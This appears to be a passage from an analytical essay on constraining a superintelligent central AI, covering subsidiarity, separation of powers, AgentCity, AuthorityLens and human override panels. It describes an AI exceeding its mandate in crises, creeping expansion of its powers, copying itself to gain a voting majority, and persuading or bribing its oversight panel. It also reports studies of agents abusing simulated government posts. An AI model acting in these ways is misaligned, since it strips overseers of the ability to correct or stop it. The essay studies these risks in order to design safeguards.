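A centre may also gain power because others hand it over. Under the principle of subsidiarity, a decision belongs at the lowest level able to make it well. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asked whether this and five other requirements of good government could survive if a superintelligent AI held the highest level. Rost assumed favourable conditions, in which the AI at least tries to do its job, a constitution restricts it to certain fields, human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate ends unless they renew it.

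Even so, Rost expects the mandate to grow in three ways. First, regions see how well the AI performs and vote to give it more to do. If they hand over 5 per cent of their remaining decisions each year, they keep only 36 per cent after 20 years, though they never voted on a transfer that large. Second, the AI acts beyond its mandate in a crisis, and its success makes people likely to approve this afterwards. Third, because fields such as power, freight and health overlap, it can nearly always find a reason to extend its work from one to the next. The remedy for the first is limits that ordinary votes can't change; for the second, emergency rules written in advance; and for the third, an independent body to settle disputes about boundaries.

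Rost argues that the central AI could easily show that lower levels are incapable of handling more and more problems. This holds only if "incapable" means worse than the AI. Suppose a vaccine program spoils 2 per cent of doses and the centre would spoil 1 per cent. The program keeps the decision under a standard that allows 3 per cent spoilage, but it loses this decision, and eventually all its others, if the standard is the best available performance. A fixed standard therefore protects the programs, but somebody has to defend it whenever the centre's better result would have saved lives. Limited capacity would also protect them, because a centre that can't do everything should concentrate on the tasks where its lead is largest. That protection weakens if the centre can run more copies of itself.

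The EU's procedure for defending subsidiarity is weak even without a superior intelligence at the top. If national parliaments with a third of the votes object to a proposed EU law within eight weeks, the European Commission must review it, but may keep it unchanged. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to strike and other collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but cited a lack of support among member governments rather than the parliaments' objections.

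Rost judged the imagined AI authority on all six requirements and found structural failures on four, meaning failures that better technology alone would not fix.

| Requirement | Question | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people follow and accept its reasons? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Non-domination | Can people prevent arbitrary interference, even if it never occurs? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
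| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels cannot? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Resilience | Can everything else continue if it fails? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Accountability | Can others examine, question and punish its conduct? | Depends mainly on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or switch it off? | Depends on technical progress |

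Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all require overseers who can judge a decision for themselves, so all three would fail together if the AI's reasoning were beyond those overseers. When one check on a central bank is weak, the other checks can still work. Even if the bank explains itself badly, legislators can question its leaders and replace them.

Rost considers the objection that standards taken from democratic theory were bound to reject a superhuman ruler, and replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards. This reply is only partly convincing, because a test can give different results for courts and central banks and still be impossible for any superhuman system to pass. Rost analysed a single AI at the top, but accepts that several AIs checking each other might improve resilience and non-domination.

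The most practical suggestion is to restrict the AI to fields where people can judge the results without following the reasoning. Officials could let an AI they don't understand manage cold storage, for example, because they can count the spoiled doses. By this standard, people should keep setting priorities, such as whether hospitals come before factories, because those decisions can't be checked by counting.

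### Dividing the centre's own powers

Constitutions also limit a government by splitting it into branches. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) apply this to large groups of AI agents with different owners. The agents make the rules, ordinary software carries them out, and people judge disputes and impose penalties. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, an earlier paper on the same design, credits the idea to Montesquieu, Locke and the framers of the US constitution.

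The agents' reasoning is hard to inspect, so the design requires them to write their rules as smart contracts, which are programs on a public blockchain that anyone can read. A plan for delivering vaccine would become law roughly as follows:

1. At least five agents sponsor a plan that divides the delivery into tasks with budgets and deadlines.
2. The agents receive data on past performance, take a trial vote and debate for up to three rounds.
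3. Each agent ranks all the competing plans, and at least 60 per cent of agents must take part. The plan that wins the most head-to-head comparisons is chosen.
4. Software rejects the plan if it exceeds the budget or breaks the constitution, which only people can change.
5. A system agent turns the plan into code from a template, and software checks that the code matches what the agents approved.

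Other agents then bid for the tasks. Ruan and Zhang planned to test the design with 200 agents over 200 rounds, and with up to 1,000 agents in a second experiment. When they published, they had completed neither experiment and had run only pilots with five agents, so the paper's figures for cooperation and productivity are predictions.

The design has at least two weaknesses that a test should examine. It relies on four system agents to register identities, chair debates, supply evidence and write the code. These tasks make up much of a centre's work, and the security analysis assumes that the agents doing them are honest. Ruan and Zhang also concede that if most agents turn hostile and the human judges fail to act, nothing else in the design would stop them.

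The other weakness is the method for detecting collusion, which flags agents that rank the plans too similarly. Five plans can be ranked in 120 ways, so if 200 agents ranked them at random, about 166 of the 19,900 pairs of agents would match exactly. Honest agents would match far more often, because they see the same evidence and may run on the same model. The system delays proposals when a suspected bloc holds a critical share of the vote, so it could delay a justified protest against the centre as easily as a plot.

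Separate branches are useful only if they can't combine. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) makes this an explicit requirement in a design for organisations' computer systems. AI agents propose actions, a fixed rule engine decides whether the policies allow them, and another layer issues permission to act. The agents can't edit the policies, and two people must sign every change. But the design depends on the rule engine receiving accurate information. If the freight program can falsify the temperature records, it can get around the rule about warm doses without changing it.

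The division of powers in practice may also differ from the one on paper. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured the division in practice in three coding assistants by identifying which parties could bring about each of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a protected file, and how many had to act together.

| Assistant and setting | Outcomes it can bring about | Outcomes that need more than one party |
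|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks for approval | 597 | 279 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 0 |
| OpenCode, building | 537 | 0 |
| OpenCode, planning | 537 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 473 |
| Gemini CLI, default with an AI reviewer | 552 | 541 |

Giving Codex full access barely changed what it could do but raised the share of outcomes it could bring about alone from 53 to 100 per cent. OpenCode's planning mode restricts ordinary file editing, but the assistant could make the same changes through typed commands. A global AI could have similar gaps. For example, a rule that the vaccine program needs the centre's consent to close a clinic does little to protect the clinic if the program can stop sending it doses.

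Chen and colleagues also found that adding agents does not necessarily divide power. If a second freight program can redirect ships by itself, one more party has that power. The power is divided when the first program needs the second's consent to redirect ships. The measure is limited because it counts an AI reviewer as a separate party even if the reviewer shares the assistant's blind spots.

There is some evidence that the structure of an institution affects how honestly AI agents behave in it. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) gave agents government posts in three simplified systems labelled communist, socialist and federal. A separate model then looked for abuses. The table shows the percentage of runs with at least one clear failure.

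| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5 | 30 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8B | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Two larger Qwen models failed in every run. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that, apart from models that fail everywhere, structure matters more than the choice of model. That is true of GPT-5-mini and Claude, whose average failure rate was 20 per cent in the socialist system and 77.5 per cent in the federal one. When the two small Qwen models are included, average failure rates range from 52.5 to 84 per cent across systems but from 43 to 97 per cent across models, so the choice of model matters more. Judging by the percentages, each combination of model and system had only about ten runs. The systems' labels are little guide to real governments, but the federal system's poor results are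 a reason to test a division of powers before trusting it.

### Many owners and many copies

All these designs keep one system and limit its centre. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in the 2026 essay *All Watched Over* that no single entity should be in charge, including the AI itself. Barak expects power to concentrate by default, because more capable AI needs ever larger data centres that few can afford. Barak attributes the United States' 250-year survival to checks and balances rather than to exceptional presidents, and wants developers to build a similar distribution of power into AI from the start. Barak also doubts that centralised means can lead to a decentralised future. That doubt applies to Goertzel's AI Nanny, which was supposed to rule first and step down later. The essay sets out aims but leaves open how to distribute the power.

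Buterin makes a more technical case for decentralisation. A system with many independent parts is less likely to fail all at once, it is harder to attack because it has no single weak point, and its members find it harder to collude against everyone else. Programs built on the same model lose most of these advantages.

Copying creates a deeper problem for checks and balances. James Madison, a framer of the US constitution, hoped that ambitious rivals would restrain each other. This works among people partly because anyone who wants power has to recruit others, who may refuse or raise the alarm. An AI can copy itself and share memories with the copies. In AgentCity every agent has one vote, so an owner with 40 of 100 agents could register 21 more and hold a majority, 61 of 121 votes. Agents have to pay a deposit to join, which makes this expensive but not impossible. Counting votes by owner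 would be better, but someone would have to keep a reliable register of owners.

One reply to this objection is that copies which always act alike share every weakness, so whatever stops one may stop them all. Another is that copies with different experiences may become rivals. Other AIs also have a reason to restrain any AI that might come to dominate them. But they would have to notice in time, and a program that improves itself on computers it already controls may give little sign of it. Limits on computing power may therefore work better than limits on the number of programs, since inspectors can count computers and measure the electricity they use.

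### Who could overrule the centre?

Rost argues that the power to overrule or dissolve an AI authority must belong to identifiable human institutions, and that using this power must not require abilities they lack. The grounds for overruling the centre should therefore be facts that people can check for themselves. A panel of officials can tell, for example, whether the centre has rationed electricity for more than seven days, but not whether it chose the best routes for 10,000 ships.

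Time limits meet this test. Rost's historical example is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate appointed in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus is said to have resigned after 16 days. Rome could expect dictators to step down because they were only somewhat more powerful than other citizens and had to live among them afterwards. A superintelligent centre would have neither restraint. Its mandate should at least end automatically unless people renew it, so that stopping the centre doesn't depend on its cooperation. Even then, renewal could become a formality once everyone relied on the centre.

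Ruan and Zhang propose a human panel that can freeze operations, change the constitution and punish owners. It would have at least five members and preferably seven, none with a stake in the agents involved. Each would post a deposit and lose it if two thirds of the panel found them at fault. They calculate that bribing enough members would cost 67 to 80 per cent of the value of the project at stake, and conclude that bribery would be irrational. But a briber who could capture the project's whole value would still make a profit of 20 to 33 per cent of that value.

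An AI that could persuade the panel might not need to bribe it. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of persuading each of seven members, independently. The unpersuaded members could then stop the centre 65 per cent of the time if that takes five votes, and 97 per cent of the time if it takes three. Expanding the centre's powers should take more votes than stopping it. Persuaded members alone could approve an expansion 35 per cent of the time if it took three votes, but only 3 per cent of the time if it took five. One very good argument might persuade all seven at once, so perhaps some members should receive their evidence from people who have no contact with the centre.

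The panel would also need a safe fallback, since it can't simply freeze a power grid. People can overrule the centre in practice only if local programs or human operators can run essential services without it, and they would have to rehearse this regularly.

### Who answers for the harm?

AgentCity holds the owner responsible when a program causes harm. Every agent has a registered human owner, any agent it creates has the same owner, and penalties go to that person. Ordinary law is less clear. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, observe that companies may use AI on a large scale without making clear who is responsible when the AI in effect makes the decisions. They propose that policy should treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Their proposal would not make these systems legal persons,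 so a person or an organisation would still have to pay any damages.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several programs cause harm together. Suppose a shipment of vaccine can survive five days without refrigeration. The grid program cuts power to a cold store for two days, the freight program then delivers the doses two days late in an unrefrigerated lorry, and the vaccine program leaves them unrefrigerated at a clinic for two more days before use. Each program is allowed to cause a gap in refrigeration of up to three days, so none has broken a rule, but the doses spoil. A register of owners lists three people, each of whom can say that their program worked correctly.

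Dividing the bill among the owners may not prevent the next loss. Suppose the spoiled doses are worth 90, and any one of the three owners could have prevented the loss by spending 40 on better refrigeration. If each owner pays a third of the damage, each saves only 30 by preventing it, so none spends the 40. An operator of the centre who has to pay the full 90 has good reason to spend 40 or to set a joint limit on the total gap. The operator could still recover the money from an owner whose program broke a rule. But an operator who pays for every program's mistakes also has a reason to control every program, so this arrangement would push the system towards central control.
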